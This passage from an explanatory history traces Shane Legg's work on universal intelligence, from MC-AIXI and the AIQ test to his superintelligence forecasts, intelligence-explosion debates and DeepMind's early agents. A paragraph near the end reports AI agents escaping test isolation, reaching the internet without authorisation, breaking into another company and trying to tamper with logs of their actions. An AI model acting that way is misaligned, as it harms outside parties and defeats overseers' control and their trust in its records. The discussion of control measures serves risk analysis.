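| Pacman | The agent sees only part of the maze and its four ghosts | 96 | 4 |

In the Tiger problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can open a door or listen for the tiger. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10, and opening the wrong one gives -100. Listening gives -1 and reports the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door after a single report gives -6.5 on average. After two reports that agree, the agent has about a 97% chance of choosing the right door, and opening it gives about 6.7 on average. The agent has to discover that listening helps, and it starts without knowing any of these numbers.

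Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI with U-Tree and Active-LZ, two earlier algorithms that also learn a model of an unknown environment. After a period of learning, they switched off exploration and measured the average reward over 5,000 rounds. MC-AIXI matched or beat both on every problem. Active-LZ kept improving but learned much more slowly. U-Tree did well on most problems, but its repeated statistical tests took so long that it ran for fewer rounds.

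This was the first demonstration that an agent based on AIXI's equation could learn a variety of tasks on an ordinary computer. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter conference paper, claimed that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". The same algorithm did handle mazes, cards and Pacman without being given their rules. But AIXI considers every computable environment, whereas MC-AIXI can model only those in which a limited number of recent bits determines the next perception. A single round of Pacman takes 26 bits, so a 96-bit memory covers less than four rounds, which is too short to build up a map of the maze.

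Veness and colleagues also chose the memory, horizon and amount of exploration separately for each problem. AIXI needs no rule for exploration, but MC-AIXI looked only 2 to 12 rounds ahead, often too few for the value of gathering information to become apparent. They therefore made it act at random some of the time. In Tiger, 99% of its actions were random at the start of learning and about 36% after 10,000 rounds.

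They also gave a theoretical argument that the agent is self-optimising in environments with a fixed limit on memory and no irreversible mistakes, meaning that its average reward approaches the best possible. They conceded that the argument was not completely rigorous.

### Measuring agents with random programs

Once several general learning algorithms existed, Legg and Veness could check whether Υ ranked them sensibly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* presents a test based on the definition of Υ, called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). By then, Legg had moved to DeepMind and Veness to the University of Alberta.

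The weights in Υ depend on shortest programs, which nobody can find in general. AIQ avoids the search by generating programs at random, bit by bit, so short programs turn up more often and no separate weighting is necessary. The score is a plain average:

AIQ = (reward in program 1 + reward in program 2 + … + reward in program N) / N

This changes the weights slightly, because every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, not just the shortest one. Legg and Veness also dropped the rule that total reward can't exceed 1, since they could not tell which programs satisfy it. Instead, each trial lasts a fixed number of rounds, with rewards between −100 and 100.

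Legg and Veness chose BF as the reference machine. BF is a programming language with only eight symbols, whose programs move along a tape of memory cells and change the numbers in them. Almost any string of these symbols is a valid program, so programs are easy to sample. In each round, the program reads the agent's recent actions, then writes a reward symbol and an observation symbol, in that order. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance.

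For example, a three-symbol program might read the agent's last action and write it out twice. With five possible actions, numbered 0 to 4, action 4 then earns 100 and action 0 earns −100. An extra bit can reverse the rewards, as on Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machines. An agent that always chooses 4 then averages zero over the two versions, while an agent that tries different actions can learn to do well in both.

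Some random programs never finish, so Legg and Veness discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a round, a limit that about 90% met. They also discarded programs that never read an action or never wrote an output, and deleted pointless instructions such as adding one and immediately subtracting it.

Random sampling gives noisy scores, so the test needs many trials. Running it on many processors made it about ten times faster. Sorting programs into groups by length and by the symbols they contain made it roughly four times more efficient, because the test could draw more samples from the groups where scores varied most. Weighting each group by its true probability kept the average unbiased. Running each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5 for most agents. A tester comparing two agents can also give both the same programs,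 so that neither gets an easier test by luck.

Legg and Veness tested six agents, generally on 10,000 programs each. In trials of 100,000 rounds, they ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

1. Random, which ignores everything and scores zero.
2. Freq, which usually repeats the action with the best average reward and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), a basic version of Q-learning that updates one state at a time.
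4. Q(λ), which also updates earlier states.
5. HLQ(λ), which uses the rule from Legg's thesis to set its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI.

They expected this order. In shorter trials every score fell, and MC-AIXI dropped in the ranking because its complex model takes longer to learn, while the other agents kept their order. Simulating more futures consistently raised MC-AIXI's score. A longer memory helped only up to about eight bits, although the measurements were too noisy to be sure.

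The ranking also stayed the same when Legg and Veness changed the reference machine. They varied the number of symbols from 2 to 20, lengthened the observations, swapped the order of observation and reward, and allowed programs more time. Larger sets of symbols slowed all the agents' learning, but the results were otherwise similar. Legg and Veness took this as a first sign that a simple, natural reference machine might be good enough, but accepted Hibbard's point that a bad one can make the measure useless.

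The evidence for this is limited. All the variants were versions of one machine, so they are weak evidence about a machine built on a different principle. Legg and Veness had helped develop the two top agents, and they searched for the best settings for every agent except Random. Part of each tuned agent's score therefore reflects tuning to BF programs, the kind of preparation Chollet wanted a measure of intelligence to discount.

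Programs of ten symbols or fewer made up almost 40% of the sampled environments, but a substantial share had more than 20 symbols, and Legg and Veness could not understand many of those with about 30. On this machine, at least, the simplest few environments therefore do not determine the whole test score.

Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiments. His results for Freq, Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) agreed well with the originals, but those for MC-AIXI did not. Changing the set of observations made no qualitative difference, as Legg and Veness had found, but changing the set of actions had some effect.

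So the test gives consistent scores for simple agents, and the discrepancy concerns the agent closest to the theory. Vadinský considered AIQ reliable overall, but sensitive to its settings and dependent on the reference machine. The differences between agents were so small that he suspected the test was not yet complex enough. Testing also took a lot of computation, because an agent with many adjustable settings needs a full test for each combination.

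### Letter series and adaptive tests

AIQ was not the first intelligence test based on Kolmogorov complexity. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, had designed the C-test in the late 1990s, before Legg started his doctorate. It asks people to continue series of letters such as these:

- a, d, g, j, … (answer: m)
- a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … (answer: g)

The first series advances three letters at a time. The second alternates between two series, one going backwards (a, z, y, x) and one skipping every other letter (a, c, e, g). Both look like ordinary IQ questions, but each has a calculated difficulty, 9 for the first and 12 for the second.

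The difficulty is a version of Kolmogorov complexity, proposed by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, that adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time. An 8-bit program that takes 1,024 steps, for example, has a total of 18. The smallest total is computable because once a search has found a program with a total of 18, it can abandon any other program as soon as its total exceeds 18.

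The search still takes a lot of computation. Legg and Veness reported that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test required running more than two trillion programs. AIQ avoids this search, but its testers know only the length of the program they sampled, not the true complexity of the environment.

Hernández-Orallo also excluded any series with a rival explanation of similar complexity. This reduces, but doesn't remove, the ambiguity of the answers and the influence of the reference machine. People's scores correlated highly with their results on a conventional IQ test, which is evidence that people find series harder when their shortest explanations are more complex. The C-test is less convincing for machines. Other researchers showed in 2003 that a program specialised for IQ questions could do reasonably well on some of them, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accepted in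 *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010) that the C-test measures at most part of intelligence.

The C-test leaves out action. Someone who continues a series doesn't have to explore or plan, and a wrong answer doesn't change what comes next. The test is related to Solomonoff induction as Υ is related to AIXI.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted to extend the test to agents that act, and to make it practical for animals and people as well as machines. In one of their examples, a chimpanzee sees a ball in one of three cells and gets a banana for pressing the matching button. They called their proposal an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still have a score, though the score becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

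Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argued that sampling environments according to their weights in Υ would waste much of a short test. They said environments should respond quickly to what the subject does, distinguish good subjects from bad ones, and not favour random behaviour. The chimpanzee's game fails the last condition, since pressing buttons at random earns a banana a third of the time. It would pass if the chimpanzee lost half a banana for each mistake. AIQ's baseline of zero for random agents came from their work.

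Their test also adapts its environments to the subject's level and gives complex environments more weight than Υ does. This weighting partly answers the objection that harder questions should earn more marks. Some versions also take the subject's speed into account, which Υ does not. But the test leaves the tester more choices than Υ does, and those choices affect the score.

ANYNT, a project that included both men, ran the first trials of a simplified version. In *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), the project first checked the test on Q-learning and then compared Q-learning with people, who did no better than the algorithm. The environments had three, six or nine randomly connected cells, and the good and bad cells changed along a fixed random path.

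Anyone who believes that people are more intelligent than a small table of numbers has to doubt either the test or the prototype. Legg and Veness blamed the prototype. They suspected that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people, and they objected that the environments no longer came from a universal machine. ANYNT's researchers kept looking for a better design. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) argued that every test in practical use either had no mathematical foundation or could not assess every kind of subject, and that most had both faults.

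The three tests that researchers actually ran differ as follows:

| | C-test | ANYNT prototype | AIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Continue a series of letters | Move between a few cells | Act in a world run by a random program |
| Measure of complexity | Program length plus log of running time | Size of the description after file compression | None needed, since long programs are rarer |
| Subjects | People | People and Q-learning | Six algorithms |
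| Main result | High correlation with IQ | People no better than Q-learning | Agents in the expected order |

The results are not directly comparable because the tests used different subjects and environments. Scores on the C-test agreed with an existing measure of human intelligence, and AIQ scores agreed with the designers' expectations about algorithms. The only test that scored people and a machine on the same scale produced an implausible result.

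### Applying the idea to language models

Testing a large language model with AIQ on 10,000 programs for 100,000 rounds each would take about 32 years at one round per second. Many copies could share the work, but each would have to learn from a very long record of meaningless symbols. AIQ suits small programs that learn from scratch and act thousands of times a second.

A test of prediction needs far fewer exchanges. *SuperARC*, a 2026 article by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, proposed testing leading AI models on how well they compress data and predict what comes next, using increasingly complex problems. The test is meant to assess claims about general intelligence and superintelligence without relying on questions and answers from people. It is closer to the C-test than to AIQ because it measures how well a system finds the rule behind some data. An agent also has to decide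 which data to collect, and such a test gives little information about that ability.

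## The thesis's case for taking superintelligence seriously

In the last chapter of his thesis, Legg asked whether anyone could build the kind of machine he had defined. He conceded that the theory would matter little if such machines were impossible, or very unlikely in any reasonable time frame. He argued that "the possibility cannot be completely discounted", and that even a small chance justified preparing because the consequences would be immense. He did not try to prove that such machines would arrive or to say when.

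This position was unfashionable in 2008. Legg described the subject as almost taboo among researchers and traced their caution to the field's early promises. In 1965 Herbert Simon had predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. When progress was much slower, funders cut their support, and many researchers stopped talking about human-level machines. By 2008 money and confidence were returning, but most researchers still doubted that they would live to see a truly intelligent machine.

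### Why the brain is not the limit

Legg began by disputing the popular belief that a machine can do only what its programmers tell it and can never surpass them. He pointed to programs that played chess and backgammon better than any human, and to one that had recently learned to play draughts perfectly. These examples disprove the belief as stated, but all were narrow systems of a kind that scores near the bottom on his own measure of intelligence.

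Others believe the mind depends on something non-physical. Legg compared this to vitalism, the old idea that living things contain a special force, and noted that people had often given mysterious explanations for things that science later explained. He accepted that nobody could rule the idea out until someone built an intelligent machine without any mysterious ingredient.

If the brain is a physical machine, one can compare its hardware with other hardware. Legg gave these figures:

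| | Brain | Machine in 2008 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 25 watts, in an organ of 1.4 kg | 10 megawatts for a large supercomputer | 400,000 times more |
| Width of a connection | 1 micrometre | 45 nanometres | About 20 times thinner |
| Signal speed | Up to 75 metres per second | 300 million metres per second | 4 million times faster |
| Signals per second | A few hundred at most | 4 billion | About 20 million times more |

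The arithmetic is correct, but the figures are rough. "45 nanometres" was the name of a generation of chips, and their wires were somewhat wider. 300 million metres per second is the speed of light in a vacuum, and resistance slows signals in a chip's thin wires to perhaps a tenth of that. Legg's figure for the brain was also too high, because only thick axons (the brain's wiring) carry signals at 75 metres per second. An insulated axon one micrometre wide carries them at about 6 metres per second. With both corrections, signals in the chip's wires are still millions of times faster.

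The comparison of power favours machines less once efficiency is considered. Later in the chapter, Legg estimated that the human cortex performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of 2008 performed 10¹⁵. If that computer used 10 megawatts, it needed 400,000 times the brain's power to do a tenth of the work. On that assumption, the brain was about 4 million times more efficient, mainly because its 10¹⁴ connections all work at once.

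Legg's conclusion holds anyway, because he was asking what is physically possible. Unlike the brain, which had to fit inside a moving animal, a machine can fill a building next to a power station. He also claimed only that someone could improve on axons by "at least a few orders of magnitude", far less than his figures suggest. A machine could also use specialised methods for tasks that brains do poorly, such as arithmetic, and copy what it knows directly to another machine. Human intelligence is unlikely to be the highest possible, but Legg acknowledged that people might be unable to build anything better.

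### Three routes to an intelligent machine

One route was to scale down a theory such as AIXI, although no attempt so far had kept much of its power. Given the limits he had proved, Legg recommended aiming for programs that predict only sequences a computer can generate with limited resources. He thought a breakthrough was more likely to start in practice, with somebody finding an elegant algorithm that efficiently predicted many kinds of sequences. Theorists could then work out which sequences it could easily predict. He named neural networks among a dozen techniques that might suddenly advance, but thought nobody could estimate the chances.

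Another route was to simulate a brain. Legg argued that this would not require understanding how the brain produces thought, because an accurate copy of the neurons and their connections would behave like the original. The simulation would not need to include the whole brain either. Legg considered the neocortex and two smaller structures the essential parts, and people born without a cerebellum, which controls movement and timing, can still think well.

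The neocortex has much the same six-layer structure throughout, although different regions handle vision, language and planning. This suggests that a single learning mechanism adapts to whatever input each region receives. Legg cited an experiment in which researchers rewired newborn ferrets to send sound to the visual region and vision to the auditory region, and each region learned to process its new input.

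Legg estimated the computing power required by multiplying 10¹⁴ connections by 100 signals per second, which gives 10¹⁶ operations per second. He expected computers of that speed within a few years, and wrote that the wait would be ten years if the estimate was 100 times too low. His hardware forecast was fairly close. Frontier, an American supercomputer, became the first to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard benchmark in 2022, fourteen years after the thesis.

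Computing power was only one obstacle to copying a brain. Legg described an IBM simulation with 8 million neurons and 50 billion connections, about the scale of a mouse's cortex, which ran at a seventh of real speed. The human cortex has about 2,000 times as many connections, so simulating it at full speed would take roughly 14,000 times as much computing power. An accurate copy also depends on knowing which neurons are firing, when they fire and how they are connected, and Legg admitted that no existing method could show this for a large area of brain.

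His last route was artificial evolution, in which a computer generates many candidate agents, keeps the better ones and varies them. Natural evolution took about 4 billion years, but Legg pointed out that 3 billion of those passed before multicellular life appeared. A programmer can skip that stage by giving the agents a virtual body. A programmer can also select directly for intelligence, whereas natural evolution favours whatever spreads genes.

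Evolving intelligent agents requires a measure of intelligence, and Legg proposed Υ. Agents would start with trivial problems, then move on to harder ones while still being tested on the easy ones. He acknowledged that nobody knew how well this would work. He also warned that if selection is too strict, the whole population soon descends from a few individuals and stops improving. He and Hutter had worked on a remedy, which is to choose a fitness level at random between the lowest and highest in the population and breed from the individual closest to it. This gives unusual individuals a better chance of surviving.

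Legg thought the greatest obstacle was computing power, and suggested asking volunteers to donate time on their computers, as people had done for the search for extraterrestrial life. The later AIQ test takes a billion rounds per agent at full length, so using it to test 1,000 agents in each of 1,000 generations would take 10¹⁵ rounds. Shorter tests would need less computation but be noisier, and Legg warned that an unreliable measure of fitness can make even simple problems practically unsolvable.

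### How the routes turned out

None of these routes led to today's most capable AI systems. Companies build these systems by training large neural networks to predict the next piece of text in enormous collections of human writing, then training them further, partly with rewards. Legg did not mention learning from human text. In his framework, an agent learns from its own perceptions and rewards, and nothing in it suggests that other agents' writings would be an especially good place to start.

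Legg's hope for a powerful sequence predictor came closest to being realized. Language models predict sequences, and this ability turned out to be useful for many other tasks. But engineers improved these models mostly by enlarging networks and datasets, not through an elegant theory. This fits Legg's expectation that such work would become mainly experimental.

Nobody has produced an intelligent machine by simulating a brain. Artificial evolution has found a smaller role. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, mentions a system that evolved faster methods of multiplying matrices and better chip circuits. In that system, language models propose changes to programs, and the programs compete on the specific task rather than on Υ.

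These outcomes don't refute Legg's argument, since he claimed only that it was not obvious that every approach would fail, and he allowed for approaches he had not discussed. But his list was a poor guide to where progress would come from.

### The intelligence explosion and the case for preparing early

Legg thought that soon after the first convincing demonstration of general intelligence in a machine, somebody would build a much larger and more powerful one. He then quoted a 1965 argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good, who imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one. This would cause an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever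 needed to make.

Good's argument works only if the improvements continue. A machine might design a slightly better successor and then find each further step harder than the last. Legg did not discuss this possibility in the thesis or estimate how fast an explosion would be. His formal theory doesn't help, because Υ doesn't measure the work needed to raise an agent's score. The score also can't exceed 1, so an agent near the maximum could gain almost nothing on this scale, however much its practical abilities grew.

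Legg concluded that people should start preparing at once because the possible consequences were so large. He observed that technology tends to advance in leaps while ethics catches up slowly, and that people had debated even racial and gender equality for centuries. If they waited until intelligent machines seemed imminent, they would have no time to think the issues through.

The argument from a small probability also assumes that early work would do some good. Legg gave a reason to expect that the questions would take a long time to answer, but said little about what work would be useful before anyone knew what the machines would be like. His main suggestion was to study AIXI, the only comprehensive mathematical theory of superintelligence at the time. He mentioned that a doctoral student, Nick Hay, was investigating whether the theory could help analyse the safety of intelligent machines.

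Legg discussed the danger only briefly. He wrote that machine intelligence might bring great wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He quoted Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely, but thought it too pessimistic. In his view, power is neither good nor evil and "amplifies intention".

That phrase covers people who use a powerful machine for good or bad purposes, but not a machine that does harm nobody intended. In his closing chapter Legg did not return to the problem of agents that control their own rewards, and he proposed no method for controlling a superintelligent machine. He called the Singularity Institute perhaps the leading organisation working on safe AI and referred readers to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings there on "Friendly AI", noting that none of these writings had yet appeared in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal.

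The formal chapters therefore contribute less to the conclusion than their place in the thesis suggests. They define "superintelligence" precisely, which makes it possible to study the subject without having a machine to examine. They also supply the proposed fitness measure and some limits on what to attempt. But they don't establish that people can build such a machine, that it would improve itself quickly or that it would be dangerous. Those claims depend on facts about hardware and brains, on Good's argument and on Legg's judgement about how societies respond to technology, so a reader could accept or reject all of them whatever they think of Υ.

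### Legg's dates and odds

Legg gave no date for human-level AI in the thesis, but he did on his blog, where he reviewed his forecast from time to time. On 31 December 2011, when he was already at DeepMind, he left it unchanged, as "a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025". A log-normal distribution has a long tail of late dates, so its mean falls after its mode, the single most likely date. Legg was forecasting "human level AGI" and assumed that no disaster, such as a nuclear war, would happen first.

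Earlier that year he answered emailed questions about the risks of AI. Asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "human-level machine intelligence", again assuming no global catastrophe, he replied 2018, 2028 and 2050. The middle of this range agrees with his blog forecast, but the range is wider. Counting from 2011, the blog's log-normal distribution, with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, reaches 10% in about 2021 and 90% in about 2036, so his emailed answers left far more room for a long delay.

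Neither forecast included a definition of the human level, so it is unclear what would count as success in 2028. Legg told his questioner that the human level was "a rather vague term", because a machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others.

He was more specific about an earlier stage, predicting in the same blog post "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years", meaning by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, almost all of it learned, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By that date separate systems could do most of these things, but no well-known system combined them. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022, with a single network that played games, described images, held conversations and controlled a robot arm, but it did not process sound.

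Legg's questioner asked him for the probability of human extinction as a result of badly designed AI. Legg replied that he thought humans would eventually die out anyway, so what mattered was whether it would happen within about a year of human-level AI. His answer was "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this." The question assumed that somebody had already built the AI badly, so these figures are not the overall chance that AI will destroy humanity, though people sometimes read them that way. Legg thought prolonged human suffering unlikely, since a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would probably do it efficiently.

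Legg ranked AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind, though he said he knew little about pathogens. He wanted much more money spent on the problem but thought the main obstacle was cultural, because few people took human-level AI seriously. He also saw a danger that, by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

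Legg had also become more cautious about early preparation. When asked whether people should work out how to make AI provably safe before building it, he called this a chicken-and-egg problem. He thought researchers could usefully study some theoretical questions, but he expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of how AGI would work. This weakens the thesis's recommendation but doesn't contradict it.

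He was more cautious about the intelligence explosion too. He expected the people who built the first human-level machine to scale it up themselves, with self-improvement coming afterwards. Self-improvement might then be very fast, or it might be impossible because even an ideal algorithm could gain less and less intelligence from extra computing power.

In 2023 Legg signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The 2026 report that he wrote with Genewein, Hutter and eleven others gives a looser forecast than those of 2011, that AGI "may come into reach for our generation, perhaps within the next decade or less". Genewein and colleagues attach no probability to this, and fourteen people wrote the report, so we can't tell from it whether Legg still held to 2028. They also allow that AGI might take longer, or might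 have effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones.

The report defines superintelligence more concretely than Legg had in the thesis, as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people. It still presents AIXI's theory as the endpoint of machine intelligence. It discusses four ways of getting from AGI to superintelligence: enlarging existing systems, new methods, large groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves AI.

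Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual trends to show how fast the inputs to AI are growing. Each year, computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on it 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. The combined growth is about 11-fold, which they round down to 10-fold. If that growth lasted a decade, developers would have the equivalent of 10 billion times as much computing power, although nobody knows how much more capable that would make AI. Their conclusion that nobody can rule out a further acceleration in progress is close to the thesis's.

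### The debate about AI that improves AI

Good's argument has since moved from the fringe to the leading AI companies. On 28 September 2026, more than twenty researchers published a paper on it. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026).

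In the thesis, Legg expected the next step after human-level AI to be a larger machine. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, concentrate on software because a developer can deploy a better program almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argued in 2025 that software improvements alone might be enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

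As AI systems do more and more of the research, they in effect add researchers, and this larger workforce then produces better AI systems. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

They cite Anthropic's figures as evidence that the first part has begun. AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic was measuring its own work, and Chan and colleagues note that success on benchmarks does not always make people more productive.

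Whether the process would speed up depends largely on *r*, the returns to research effort. In a simple version of the model, each doubling of cumulative research doubles the efficiency of AI software *r* times, and the automated workforce grows in proportion. If *r* is 1.5, one doubling of research makes the workforce 2.8 times as large. The next doubling needs twice as much research, so it takes only 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 0.5, the workforce becomes only 1.4 times as large, and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

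Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, they calculate that full automation would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. They warn that the estimates depend on little data and simplified assumptions.

Other constraints could well slow or prevent an explosion. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and if those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Training time is another limit, since a leading model can take three months or more to train. In the simple model with *r* at 1.5, if the first doubling of research took a year, the fifth would take three months and the ninth about three weeks, which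 would be impossible if every step required a new three-month training run.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time taken to produce each new generation rapidly approaches zero. He concludes that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. But he also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never reaches infinity, so there could still be a dramatic acceleration even if infinite growth is ruled out.

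Researchers also disagree about what the present evidence means. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. Its report describes some observers who expect full automation and a rapid acceleration, and others who see AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Academics tend to be more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Chan and colleagues say that gains from automation are not yet large enough to start an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

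Their account of the danger goes well beyond "amplifies intention". They describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Without OpenAI intending it, agents instead communicated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

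Chan and colleagues also propose practical measures, which Legg left out. They would require companies to report how much of their research AI is doing, and they want governments to develop ways to constrain an explosion before one begins. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper, lists a speed limit on capability growth, secure environments cut off from outside networks, and the means to shut down risky experiments. These measures would give people more time and more control over the research, but they would not ensure that a superintelligent machine shared human aims.

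## From the definition to DeepMind's general learning agents

### Two founders with different starting points

In October 2009, sixteen months after defending his thesis, Legg gave a free public talk on machine superintelligence at Birkbeck College in London. The host was the UK Transhumanist Association, whose members hope technology will take people beyond their natural limits. Legg planned to cover the main topics of his thesis, from the definition of intelligence to Solomonoff induction and AIXI, along with MC-AIXI, which had appeared that September. He thought AI researchers might find better ways to reach their goal if they had a clearer idea of it. He planned to end by asking whether AI researchers could learn anything useful from the brain, and whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea.

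Legg now worked at the Gatsby unit, where researchers build mathematical models of how brains learn. There he met Demis Hassabis, who had just finished a doctorate on memory and imagination.

Hassabis had become interested in intelligence through games. He told The Times Magazine that playing chess seriously as a child made him wonder what intelligence was and how his brain came up with ideas. As a teenager he helped design *Theme Park*, a game in which the AI reacted to the way each person played. According to Fast Company, children sent in screenshots of parks that the designers hadn't known anyone could build. Hassabis later ran his own games studio, and by the time he met Legg he had his own reasons for wanting to build a thinking machine.

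Legg introduced Hassabis to a small community that already took the idea seriously. According to *Book Review*, a reader's essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), these contacts included Hutter, Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Book review*, another reader's assessment on LessWrong, quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", meaning those who expected superintelligent machines to transform the world. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, so his book is good evidence of how Hassabis remembers the founding but weaker evidence of what Legg's ideas contributed.

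In August 2010, a few months before they started a company, Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference run by the institute that had awarded Legg his prize. Legg spoke about universal measures of intelligence, still presenting the definition as a way to measure intelligence. Hassabis was looking to the brain for a way to build it, and his talk, according to DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis*, was "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI".

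Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in November 2010, although UCL ELLIS's *General Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the abstract of a talk by Hassabis, gives the date as 2011. Fast Company describes the founding aim as algorithms that could at least match human cognitive ability. Like Υ, this aim is general, but it uses people as the standard, which Legg had deliberately avoided in his thesis.

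Legg's concern about the dangers carried over into DeepMind. In a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he said that the company had always had a group working on AGI safety, but that hiring for it was hard. Around 2013, its first recruit would work on safety only part-time because he feared that giving up other research would damage his career. Legg's account suggests that the last chapter of his thesis, on whether to build superintelligent machines, had a more direct effect on how the company was organised than his equation for intelligence did.

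### Colleagues from the thesis

Four people whom Legg thanked in his thesis later worked at DeepMind. Tom Schaul and Daan Wierstra were in the reading group that checked his chapters. Alex Graves and Laurent Orseau were among the colleagues, at IDSIA and elsewhere, whom he thanked for helpful conversations.

Wierstra was one of DeepMind's earliest employees. He and Graves co-wrote its first Atari paper in 2013, and Schaul joined that year after a research post in New York. Orseau was publishing from DeepMind by 2016. Joel Veness, the lead designer of MC-AIXI, had joined by 2015, and Hutter arrived in 2019. As chief scientist, Legg was closely involved in recruitment, so his old contacts probably played a part in these hires.

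The hiring of Wierstra and Graves doesn't show that they brought the definition to DeepMind. Both specialized in neural networks, which also interested other researchers at IDSIA, and DeepMind had obvious reasons to hire them whatever they thought of Υ.

Schaul provides a closer link. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), he, Julian Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed making Legg and Hutter's definition practical by testing agents on a sample of games. A computer would generate the games from a language for describing their rules. They also adjusted the measure to allow for limited time. DeepMind published results on Atari games two years later, but there is no evidence that the proposal led to that work.

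Legg listed DeepMind as his affiliation on *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, his 2011 AIQ paper with Veness. They wrote that without a more precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build general machines would have no reliable way to measure progress. They wanted a suite of general tests, each emphasising a different aspect of intelligence.

Legg and Veness also considered a more realistic reference machine, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. At the extreme, the measure would simulate reality, with agents meeting each challenge as often as in the real world. They chose the tiny BF language because a realistic machine would be much harder to build. Legg wanted to use the definition to guide research in DeepMind's early days, but the papers on the company's best-known agents report game scores, not AIQ.

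### One algorithm for many Atari games

The games came from the Arcade Learning Environment, a testing platform that Marc Bellemare, Yavar Naddaf, Veness and Michael Bowling developed at the University of Alberta and described in 2012. It lets a program play games written for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console. Bellemare and colleagues wanted to test general ability without tailoring a program to each task, and cited Legg's thesis and Hutter's book among earlier attempts to formalise that aim. They argued that games written by other people for human players would be free of the researchers' own biases.

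Volodymyr Mnih, Koray Kavukcuoglu, David Silver and colleagues (2013) described DeepMind's first agent for these games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent became known as DQN (deep Q-network). It receives only the screen image and the score. The last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, go into a neural network with one output for each joystick action. Each output estimates the discounted total of future points if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes acts at random to explore.

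The network learns by Q-learning, the method behind several of the agents in the AIQ tests. Each estimate moves towards a target, which is the latest reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. Q-learning can easily become unstable with a large neural network. One reason is that successive screens are nearly identical, so training on them in order is very repetitive. Mnih and colleagues therefore had the agent store its last million experiences and train on 32 drawn at random each time. Another problem is that adjusting the network changes the targets as well as the estimates, which can make both drift upwards together. In a later version, they took the targets from a separate copy of the network that the program updated only after every 10,000 adjustments.

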